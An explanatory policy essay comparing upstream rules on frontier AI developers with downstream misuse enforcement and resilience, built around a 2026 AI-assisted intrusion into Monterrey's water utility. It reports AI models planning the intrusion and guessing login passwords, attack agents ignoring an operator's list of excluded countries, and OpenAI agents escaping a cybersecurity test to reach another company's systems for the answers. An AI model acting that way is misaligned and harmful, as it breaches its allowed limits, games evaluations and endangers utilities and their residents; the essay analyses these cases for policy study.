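# Resilience and misuse enforcement as industry's alternative to regulating frontier AI models

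## Where rules can apply: the model, the user and the target

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and laws often define them by the computing power used in training. Many of the models' skills can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find a security hole for a network's owner can also find it for a thief. Since about 2023, legislators, developers and investors have argued over where the law should apply.

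One option is an upstream rule, a legal duty on those who develop or release a model. The duty might be to test the model, to disclose the results, to obtain a license or to limit the release. The other option is a downstream measure, which comes after a model is available and either goes after people who misuse it or protects those they might harm. Many AI investors, some developers and several governments have favored downstream measures. Some upstream rules exist all the same. *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer for policymakers, describes two state laws of late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which oblige large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. (The primer draws the line elsewhere: it counts only chips, cloud computing and data as upstream, and puts model developers downstream.)

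### One attack, from training to recovery

In January 2026, an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organizations. The industrial security company Dragos analyzed more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written attack scripts, and published its findings that May.

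According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. While mapping the network, Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the utility's industrial equipment. It flagged the server as a valuable target, though the intruder had not been looking for one. A single password guarded the login page. Claude read the vendor's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the control systems.

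If one of the passwords had worked, quite a few people would have had a chance to change the outcome at some point between the training of the model and the repair of the pumps.

The earliest opportunity to prevent misuse is during training. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with an attack, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from it. A government can require a license for training runs above a set amount of computing power, restrict exports of advanced chips, or require cloud companies to identify their customers. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that these tools are blunt because nobody can tell good uses from bad ones at this stage. For example, a model that cannot spot a weak login page cannot help the utility's own security staff find it.

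Next the developer decides how to release the model. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or open it to a few customers first and the public later. It can also publish the trained parameters, known as weights, for anyone to download. This makes it an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw or monitor after release. At this stage, government can require tests before release or forbid the release. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a power to forbid releases, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

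Access is the stage at which a particular person starts using the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for signs of an attack and close accounts. Whatever controls the two commercial services had in the Monterrey case, they did not stop the intruder from using both extensively. If the intruder had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer would have had no account to close.

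How much that matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. The cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, as Sabin reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026). Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%, so the top three must all have been models whose developers still controlled access. Frenos did not name the models, and a plan is not yet a working attack. Still, on these figures, access controls in October 2026 covered the models best at planning attacks, but not a foreign open-weight model that succeeded more than a third of the time.

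Once the intruder uses the model against a victim, police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies take over. They use criminal law, agreements between countries on pursuing suspects, and technical methods for tracing an intrusion to its source. Nobody has publicly identified the Monterrey intruder.

Whether the misuse becomes harm depends largely on the utility and its equipment suppliers. In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used line of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. Water was among the most targeted sectors. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) mostly recommends routine precautions, which include listing the controllers a utility owns, installing security patches, taking the devices off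 the open internet, setting passwords, and watching for connections at odd hours. Others can help by passing on warnings. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, circulated a summary of the Monterrey case, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), one day after Dragos published.

Recovery is the last stage, and American towns went through it in the summer of 2026. Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that hackers had attacked water systems in several states, and that some utilities took their systems offline, ran them by hand and told residents to boil their water. Sabin reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that the hackers had changed the water pressure in some towns, but the disruption was limited. AI's role is unclear. The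 five agencies described the scripts they had found as reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks. Recovery depends on plant operators who still know how to run the pumps manually, and on local officials with a repair plan and money to compensate those who lost out.

### What the model added

Monterrey also shows why people who study the same attack can disagree about how much the model contributed. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools and information. If an attacker could have done the same with a search engine and a free hacking manual, the marginal risk is close to zero and a rule on the model would achieve little.

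By one reading, Claude added little here. Dragos found that the techniques were already public and that current models bring no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. But Dragos estimated that Claude had cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Claude had also supplied the knowledge of industrial equipment that the intruder seemed to lack. Similarly, the scripts described in the August advisory drew on public information and a freely available programming library, but the agencies still judged that AI had dramatically cut the skill and time an attacker needs.

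The models added almost nothing to the set of known techniques, but they may have greatly increased the number of people who can carry out those techniques in an afternoon, which is what a small utility has to worry about.

### Punishing the attacker and protecting the utility

Industry arguments for downstream measures often combine punishing people who misuse AI with hardening their targets, though the two work quite differently.

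Courts can punish only defendants they can reach. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that foreign adversaries and anonymous attackers are often out of reach, and that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence. Attacks on water systems raise both problems. The Monterrey intruder is unknown, and American officials suspect that hackers backed by Iran carried out the summer attacks in the United States.

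Hardening a target works even if the defender doesn't know who the attacker is. A controller that is off the internet is equally hard for a teenager and a foreign intelligence service to reach. But somebody has to do the work in a very large number of places. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public water systems, many of them poorly defended. Many operators of critical services are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt the service.

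Hardening targets can also require regulation. During the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The 2026 attacks revived calls for minimum standards, along with more funding and intelligence sharing, as Jones reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026). Such a standard is a downstream measure but still a mandate, and it falls on a town's water department rather than the company that trained the model. Anyone who would rather harden targets than regulate developers therefore needs to explain who would pay for it.

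### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known scholarly framework for downstream measures. It describes a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users (diffusion), a user does something potentially harmful with it, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures that act on the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Measures that act on the other three, which the paper calls adaptation, reduce the expected damage from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation therefore takes as settled which models exist and who can use them.

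Adaptation comes in three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt. Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some of the attacks by keeping staff contact details private, defend against the rest with training and warning tools, and limit the damage by seeding its servers with false documents so that a thief gets less real information.

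Punishment counts as avoidance in this scheme, which may look odd, since a trial comes after the crime. The authors' reasoning is that a credible threat of punishment does its main work beforehand, on people deciding whether to attack. Hardening a target is defense. The framework therefore keeps apart the two things that industry arguments tend to join. Applied to the water utility, it looks like this:

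| Stage | Who can act | Instruments | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, chip and cloud suppliers, legislatures | Refusal training, licenses, export controls | Changes the capability |
| Release | Developers, governments | Testing, staged release, power to block | Changes who has it |
| Access | Companies that host models | Customer checks, monitoring, closing accounts | Changes who has it |
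| Misuse | Police, prosecutors, intelligence agencies | Criminal law, international agreements, tracing | Avoidance |
| Harm | Utilities, equipment makers, water regulators | Patches, passwords, taking devices offline | Defense |
| Recovery | Utilities, local governments | Manual operation, repair plans, compensation | Remedy |

Resilience, the term industry and governments use most, means society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm at a given level of AI capability and access. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, meaning the ability to repeatedly identify risks, work out possible responses, put them in place and measure whether they help.

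Their reasons for wanting more of it overlap with the industry's. As training gets cheaper, controls on developers have to cover more companies and groups. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards also fail. Users get around them with prompts, people with the weights can remove them cheaply, and thieves can steal the weights.

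The paper therefore concludes that controls on models are not enough, but not that governments should drop them. It offers adaptation as a complement, and its recommendations include several things an upstream rule might require: tests before deployment, reports to government on development plans, outside scrutiny of high-stakes releases, and staged release, which gives everyone else time to prepare. The first step of the cycle relies on such information, because a water regulator, for example, cannot prepare for a capability it first hears about on the day of the attack.

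A plain-language companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares the task with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, which the essay attributes to speed limits, awareness campaigns, changed attitudes to drunk driving, seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones. The analogy is good, but manufacturers had to build seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones into the car, which is closer to an upstream rule than to a downstream measure.

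The 2024 paper explicitly makes no claims about the merits of the particular measures it lists. It shows where defenses could go, but does not estimate how much they could reduce the danger if there were no controls on models.

### Replacement or escape

Economists call two measures substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises the other's value.

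The water case shows both relations. If every utility took its controllers off the internet, limiting what models know about those controllers would be less useful, so the two measures would be substitutes. If a developer held a model back for three months and utilities used the time to install patches, the delay and the patching would each make the other more useful, so they would be complements. Which relation dominates is partly an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between hacking and, say, biological weapons.

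Legislators have to act before the question is settled, and in the United States much of the fight is over preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. A federal bill drafted in June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development, which are upstream rules, for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also have extended a downstream measure, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which helps companies and government exchange warnings about attacks. The Senate draft of that September would also have overridden state AI laws, but it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and given the federal government power to block unsafe models. One can therefore infer little about a company's view of upstream rules from its support for preemption without knowing what federal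 duties would come with it.

In the wider argument, too, it is unclear whether companies prefer downstream measures because they think these can replace upstream rules or because they want to escape those rules. The second motive is regulatory avoidance, which means backing a policy mainly because it spares the backer from regulation, whatever its effect on risk. A company can have both motives, and an argument that serves its interests can still be correct. Speeches and position papers are poor evidence of motive, since a sincere believer and an opportunist would write much the same ones. Conduct is better evidence, especially where a downstream measure would burden the company, for example by requiring it to fund a utility's defenses or accept liability for what its model helped an intruder do.

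## The case for regulating the use of AI and leaving its development alone

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has published one of the most detailed cases for downstream measures. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a financial stake in the outcome. It favors use-based regulation, under which governments punish harmful conduct with AI and place no special duties on building a model.

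In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a conversation from 2025, the firm's policy staff trace the dispute to the congressional hearings of 2023. Licensing was one of the ideas under discussion, and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, recalls in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* that some companies and the administration at the time supported it. Licensing particularly threatens open-weight models, because their developers can promise a regulator very little about what people will do with models they download.

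In July 2024, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the number one threat to "Little Tech", their term for startups. Perault set out the argument on AI in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* in January 2025. The firm sent its recommendations to the White House that March, as Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault reported in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. It later wrote a nine-part plan for Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which concedes considerably more than Perault's essay did.

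### Hammers, protocols and aircraft

If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't regulate how hammers are made. Perault argues that the same approach built the internet. Congress did not regulate TCP/IP, the protocol that moves data between computers, or HTTP and SMTP, which carry web pages and email. Anyone could build on these protocols, and anyone who used them to break the law was liable. Rules about conduct also don't go out of date when the technology changes, and they leave harmless users alone.

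The history is selective, though. In the United States, explosives manufacturers need a federal license, drug companies have to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, aircraft makers need approval for their designs, and carmakers have to meet safety standards and recall defective cars. Even computers have to meet federal limits on radio interference. Legislators have mostly settled for punishing the user when one misuse does limited damage, but they have tended to add rules on the product when a single failure can kill many people or when buyers can't judge the danger themselves.

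Whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or an aircraft depends on what it can do. At least one large developer has favored regulating models like aircraft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in June 2026 modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

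The hammer comparison also depends on the user controlling the tool. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, a16z, 2026) describes an operator who set a few hundred AI agents on a print-management server used by schools and offices. The agents ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, a16z, 2026) recounts how, that same summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. No customer had misused the agents in that case. One could treat OpenAI as the user and apply ordinary hacking law to it, but a law that governs how a developer runs its tests is already close to a rule on development.

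### Laws already on the books

Perault also argues that existing law rarely makes an exception for AI. Fraud is still illegal when someone commits it with a chatbot, and civil rights law still applies when an employer screens applicants with software. In the roadmap, a16z asks Congress to make this explicit and to have the Justice Department and other agencies look for gaps. Enforcement may also need more money to give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share what they know.

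The case for regulating use rather than development is persuasive for common harms. Knowing how much computing power went into a model doesn't help the victim of a voice-cloning scam. Many bills would require developers to write impact assessments, but Perault doubts that these would often prevent fraud.

But his examples are crimes with an identifiable culprit and a victim whom a court can compensate. Rules on AI development mostly target other harms. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Perault for the Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, worries about developers that secretly use AI to speed up their own research, and that run new models internally with weaker safeguards than they apply to public ones. Fraud statutes do not cover a model that nobody outside the company has used, and Labenz thinks some of the harms from these practices could be irreversible, so only prevention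 would help.

The firm wants more than punishment where children are concerned. The roadmap would require companies to give parents controls over a minor's use, tell minors that they are talking to a machine, and prepare procedures for users who mention suicide. These duties fall on the finished service rather than on model training, so they are compatible with Perault's distinction. But they apply before anyone is hurt, which shows that the firm accepts prevention for some harms.

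### A number that ages

A rule on AI development has to define which models it covers, and many proposals do this by the number of operations used in training. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at a16z, calls any such number "a time bomb" in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations per second, roughly a thousand times as many as the AI chips of a decade earlier.

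A fixed computing threshold would take a fairly long time to reach hobbyists. A safety bill circulating in Congress in October 2026, which Anthropic reportedly drafted, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). One H100 running at full speed would need about 79 years to perform that many. If chips become a thousand times faster again, one chip would need about a month, and the law would then cover hobbyists. Congress could let an agency raise the threshold before then. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

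A second problem, which is harder to fix, is deciding whose operations to count when a startup takes an open-weight model and trains it further, as many do, for example on legal documents. The law could count the startup's operations, the original developer's, or both, but the startup may not know the original figure. If a statute counted only what each company adds, a large developer could split its training among several companies. Thresholds based on training cost have the same problem. Appenzeller adds that a few PhD students can now raise more than $100 million, the total training cost at which a pending New York bill would have applied.

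a16z therefore prefers to sort companies by revenue, because a company with large sales can probably afford lawyers. California's disclosure law already reserves a category for developers with more than $500 million. The firm objects that one startup reached that annual rate in about 15 months with few employees, and would be in the same class as Google. That is awkward for the startup, but by the firm's own reasoning it could hire a lawyer.

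The larger problem is that revenue indicates whether a developer can handle the burden of a rule, but not what its model can do. Computing power is a rough guide to that. Those PhD students might train a model close to the frontier before selling anything, and a revenue threshold would exempt them and leave their model untested.

### Who can afford the lawyers

Appenzeller describes seven-person startups where most of the staff have doctorates in computer science, nobody has a legal background, and much of the funding goes to computing. To write an impact report, they would have to hire someone or pay an outside firm, and a competitor could get ahead in the meantime. A large company like Google already has lawyers. The logic is sound, because a fixed cost weighs more on a small company.

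*The Evidence Gap* (2026), by Ramaswamy and Perault, argues that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits. That shortage of data is just as much of a problem for the firm's own claims about cost. A seven-person company with little revenue also escapes the heaviest duties of a law like California's. Perault replies that startups should be able to compete at the frontier, so exempting everyone below it doesn't address his concern. This is a fair reply for the few startups that try, but it has little bearing on the rest of the firm's portfolio, which Appenzeller says typically builds on models that others have trained.

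Perault and his colleague Collin McCune also think that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose a model must reach a certain score on a test from CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, before its developer can release it. The largest developers would advise on the test, and over time it would fit their models. Perault regards such a requirement as licensing, even if the bill calls it something else. He has the same worry about voluntary certification that gives a company some protection from lawsuits, because a startup that can't afford the certificate has to compete without the protection.

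### Do large developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Large developers asked for federal rules in 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint that June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), citing growing capabilities in hacking and biological misuse. The firm suspects that such companies want to hold back competitors, but they might simply believe what they say about the danger.

It is hard to tell whether a company supports a rule because it worries about the danger or because the rule would hold back its competitors. Its willingness to accept a burden proves little, since a rule that costs every company money can still benefit the largest one if it costs smaller ones more. Support for a low, fixed threshold is also ambiguous. Startups will eventually cross such a threshold, which could help larger companies, but someone who thinks a capability is dangerous would also want a fixed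 threshold, because the capability doesn't become safer when it becomes cheaper.

Open-weight models offer a better test of the charge that developers want to use the law against rivals. These models compete directly with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so a developer with that motive would have strong reason to support a ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic joined the chipmaker Nvidia in opposing blanket bans. This is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, but a company can oppose a blanket ban and still support narrower limits that hurt its competitors.

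California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The effects of such laws are easier to study than developers' motives for supporting them. If the laws protect incumbents, fewer new companies would be likely to attempt frontier models, and some would be likely to keep their size or training runs just below a threshold. These effects could occur whether the developers' support was sincere or cynical.

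The firm's own interests deserve the same scrutiny. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, found the talk of Little Tech hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. Perault replies to such suspicions that the firm's funds run for ten years and would suffer if AI products caused a string of disasters and the market crashed. That gives the firm a reason to care about safety, but only about harms large or visible enough to hurt its investments.

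### Waiting for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that legislators should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. He wrote that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election. He did think that one control further up the chain, export restrictions on chips, had probably done some good.

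Casado's standard is stricter than the usual one because he counts only a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Models that let many more people carry out known attacks, the worry raised by the Monterrey case, might not qualify. The roadmap has a similar problem. It warns that AI could let people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure, but then denies that AI adds any new risk on balance, because defenders have it too. Having AI may offset the risk for a bank with a large security team, but hardly for a town's water department.

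By autumn 2026, a16z's own security writers were describing a very different threat. In *Patch or Die* (2026), De la Garza and Lackey told the firm's companies that attackers were finding and exploiting vulnerabilities faster than ever before. They suggested doubling the share of technology budgets spent on security and delaying new products until every known vulnerability was patched. The attack on the print-management server had compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator started with an empty workspace and first broke in less than four hours later.

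There is now evidence from cybersecurity, at least, and not all of it supports upstream rules. According to Ezra and Zhang, the agents in that attack ran on a cheap open-weight model, not a frontier model from an American company. A duty on large American developers would probably not have stopped the attack, which supports Appenzeller's remark that "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules." But by then it was also too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

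Waiting for harm before regulating is a good policy when the first harm is small, because legislators can learn from it at little loss, but a bad one when the first harm is enormous. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. A rule that cut that chance by a tenth would be worth $100 million a year (0.1 × 0.001 × $1 trillion). A legislature that waited for the disaster before acting would wait a thousand years on average and then bear the full loss. But anyone can justify almost any rule this way by inventing the probability, so Casado's demand for evidence has some force.

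Tests can supply evidence before anyone is hurt. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock describes how Trump administration officials dismissed national security risks from AI for months, until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, changed the debate. Legislators who wait for evidence need someone to run such tests and publish the results.

### What the roadmap concedes

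a16z accepts part of this. Its roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for national security capabilities, including helping with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and evading human control. In the 2026 conversation, McCune was willing to make CAISI permanent and Perault was open to having companies test their models on benchmarks chosen from several options, but neither would let a test result block a release.

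Developers of base models would also have to publish some "AI model facts": who built the model, when it came out, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports, and the terms of use. This is a light rule, but still an upstream one. A utility could not use these facts to determine whether a model can plan an attack on its pumps. The roadmap also exempts "less powerful models", so someone has to draw a line between more and less powerful models, which Appenzeller says nobody can do.

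Enforcement agencies would get more money, staff and technical expertise. The roadmap would also have judges give defendants credit for good-faith safeguards.

The firm's most important concession is that Congress should take the lead in regulating how companies develop models. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, explains the idea in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* by comparing AI to cars, saying that California may set its own speed limits but shouldn't redesign the engine for everyone. The comparison fits poorly with the firm's earlier hammer analogy, because the federal government regulates cars quite heavily. For decades California also set its own limits on exhaust, with federal permission, and carmakers changed their engines to meet them. Given this concession, the firm objects less to rules on development than to state rules and to federal rules that could stop a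 release.

In the second half of 2026 the firm put more of its effort into defense. In an interview with Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz still argued that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. In October, in *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a partner at the firm and a former White House cybersecurity official, announced a nonprofit to give public institutions AI and security tools.

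Her plan of November 12 went further. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*, the plan would require the heads of power, water, hospital and other companies to commit to taking control systems off the open internet and to show that they can run essential services by hand for 72 hours. Company boards would vouch for progress, and industry groups would report on it every month. EconoTimes describes the AI laboratories' role as helping equipment makers build software copies of physical systems, on which operators can test repairs.

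## The case that controls on models leak and defenses should come first

Some advocates of putting defenses first work at universities rather than venture capital firms. The best known are Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because factories had to change their whole layout before they could benefit.

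In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two authors acknowledge that attackers don't have to reorganize anything, so they argue separately about misuse. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most hands by restricting development, release or access. They think such restrictions will leak and that governments should put their effort into resilience instead.

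### A harmless request for an email

Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into giving up a password. The criminal's software reads social media profiles, picks a target, asks a model for a persuasive email and later logs in with whatever the employee typed. The model receives only the request for the email, which contains nothing to distinguish fraud from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a developer can either make the model refuse so often that honest users suffer, or leave it useful to criminals. They would rather improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which help whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

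This argument is convincing for requests that look innocent, but many don't. In the Monterrey case, Claude had enough information to single out a server that led to a water utility's industrial equipment. A company that hosts a model can also look at everything else an account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse slows down casual attackers, and they don't want developers to stop, but they don't think it can be the main defense.

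### Uranium and software

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are big enough for satellites and inspectors to find. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, argues that AI has no equivalent. He reasons that the methods are published, anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and a data center training a model looks from the outside much like one forecasting the weather. He places biological weapons between the two, because companies that make DNA to order can check the orders for dangerous sequences.

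Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison and estimate that rivals, especially governments, can match the best models within months, so nonproliferation can delay them by only about that long. (Researchers now measure the size of this gap.) A government that wanted a longer delay would need to license models, restrict open-weight releases and limit access even to models that companies host themselves. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch more and more people. They expect the same demands to return with the next powerful digital technology, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

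They are right that the demands would grow, but they overstate the lack of a bottleneck. Koonin writes that a bedroom can now be a laboratory. Yet at the speed chips reach in practice, which is well below their maximum, a single H100 would need several centuries of training to reach the threshold in the safety bill before Congress. Ten thousand rented chips could do it in about a month, but a cloud company would notice an order of that size and could ask who had placed it. Someone in a bedroom could realistically run or modify a model that someone else has trained, so most of the leak starts when a developer publishes the weights. A law can regulate publication, at least in the developer's own country.

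Koonin also doubts that countries would keep to an agreement limiting AI. Governments have signed one climate treaty after another and missed their targets, and AI offers military advantages that clean air does not. Voters would resist too, since a halt would deny them better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development. These are strong objections to a treaty to stop development, but much weaker ones to a national rule that delays a release by a few weeks for testing. He rejects mandatory release tests because models have too many uses and risks for a fixed test to cover, and because the technology changes too fast.

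### How much power is too much?

The 2026 Knight essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the "normal technology" thesis and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He cited Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60 percent chance that this would happen by 2028. He also argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep some products off the market.

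Narayanan and Kapoor reply by asking what makes an intervention extraordinary, and they give three marks:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An executive order banning open-weight models would be about as extraordinary as possible. If Congress debated and passed a law creating a power to block unsafe models, that power would have the first two marks but not the third.

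The second mark assumes that a developer is a bystander when someone misuses its model. That is plausible for the developer of an email generator, but much less so for a company whose own agents break out of a test and into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

*AI as Normal Technology* also rejects attempts to settle the matter by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can predict car accidents from millions of earlier ones, but there is no such record for AI disasters, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The paper argues that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But the same ignorance affects any forecast that defenses will be good enough.

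Their answer to Thompson is strongest where they ask him to name a limit, such as whether he would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. If he doesn't name one, they expect the demands for controls to escalate. But they acknowledge that Thompson had been vague about the restrictions he wanted, so much of their case is against a system of controls they worked out themselves.

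They have less to offer on self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. That exception is large, because if one company's models began to improve themselves quickly, rivals might no longer catch up within months, and towns and hospitals would have less time to prepare. The 2025 essay allows for being wrong. It separates policies that help in any future, such as early warning systems, from policies that could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as open releases, and it recommends the second kind only "cautiously".

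### Bombs, encryption and bug-finders

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on three earlier disputes over dangerous knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions.

The fight over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, lasted longer. The federal government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a back door for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption program on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive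 branch decisions eventually removed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

The encryption case shows that a government can badly misjudge the harm a restriction will do, and that software is hard to stop at a border. The comparison with AI has a serious weakness, though, because encryption mainly protects its user. A criminal can use it to hide messages, but not to break into someone's computer.

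Automated bug-finding is a closer match. Fuzzers feed huge numbers of odd inputs into software to see what makes it fail, and symbolic execution engines analyze the paths a program could take. These tools have long found far more flaws than people could by hand, and anyone can download them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers. If developers made models useless for this work, defenders could no longer use them, but determined attackers would train their own.

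But a fuzzer only finds a flaw and leaves the rest of the attack to a skilled person. The agents in the 2026 print-management attack did far more of the work. The defenders in the fuzzer case were also mostly software makers with security teams, not schools. The paper acknowledges that earlier transitions were painful. It recalls that 15-year-olds once knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline, and suggests that government help with security might have reduced the damage.

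### What they would build

For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use AI tools to attack the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and governments on the owners' behalf and report what they find. They would also extend bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who report flaws, to products outside the technology industry. They describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants as "important but insufficient on their own".

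The proposed defenses for biology focus on what an attacker needs besides information: materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and authorities would track access to dangerous materials. AI could help identify the riskiest new compounds. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous substances with AI's help, to find gaps in the system before a terrorist does. These measures would also help against an attacker who never used a chatbot.

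They prefer many defenses because a single barrier is brittle. If nonproliferation is the main protection, one theft of model weights, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, can defeat it everywhere at once. Five defenses that each stop only half of attacks let about 3% through (0.5⁵) if they fail independently, compared with 10% for a single control that stops 90%.

That proviso matters because thousands of utilities using the same controller with the same flaw will fail together, much as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. The paper uses that same example to argue against relying on a few AI models. Layers also protect one target at a time, and an attacker who doesn't care which town loses its water can look for one with no layers. In any case, the arithmetic is a reason to add defenses rather than remove one, so a control on models could still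 be one of the five even if it leaks badly.

Biological defense also has a chokepoint in DNA screening, which works only if suppliers recognize a dangerous order. Koonin warns that AI could help design new sequences that existing databases miss. He also notes that leading AI executives signed a letter that called for stricter regulation of DNA sequences but left open whether biosecurity rules should apply to their own companies.

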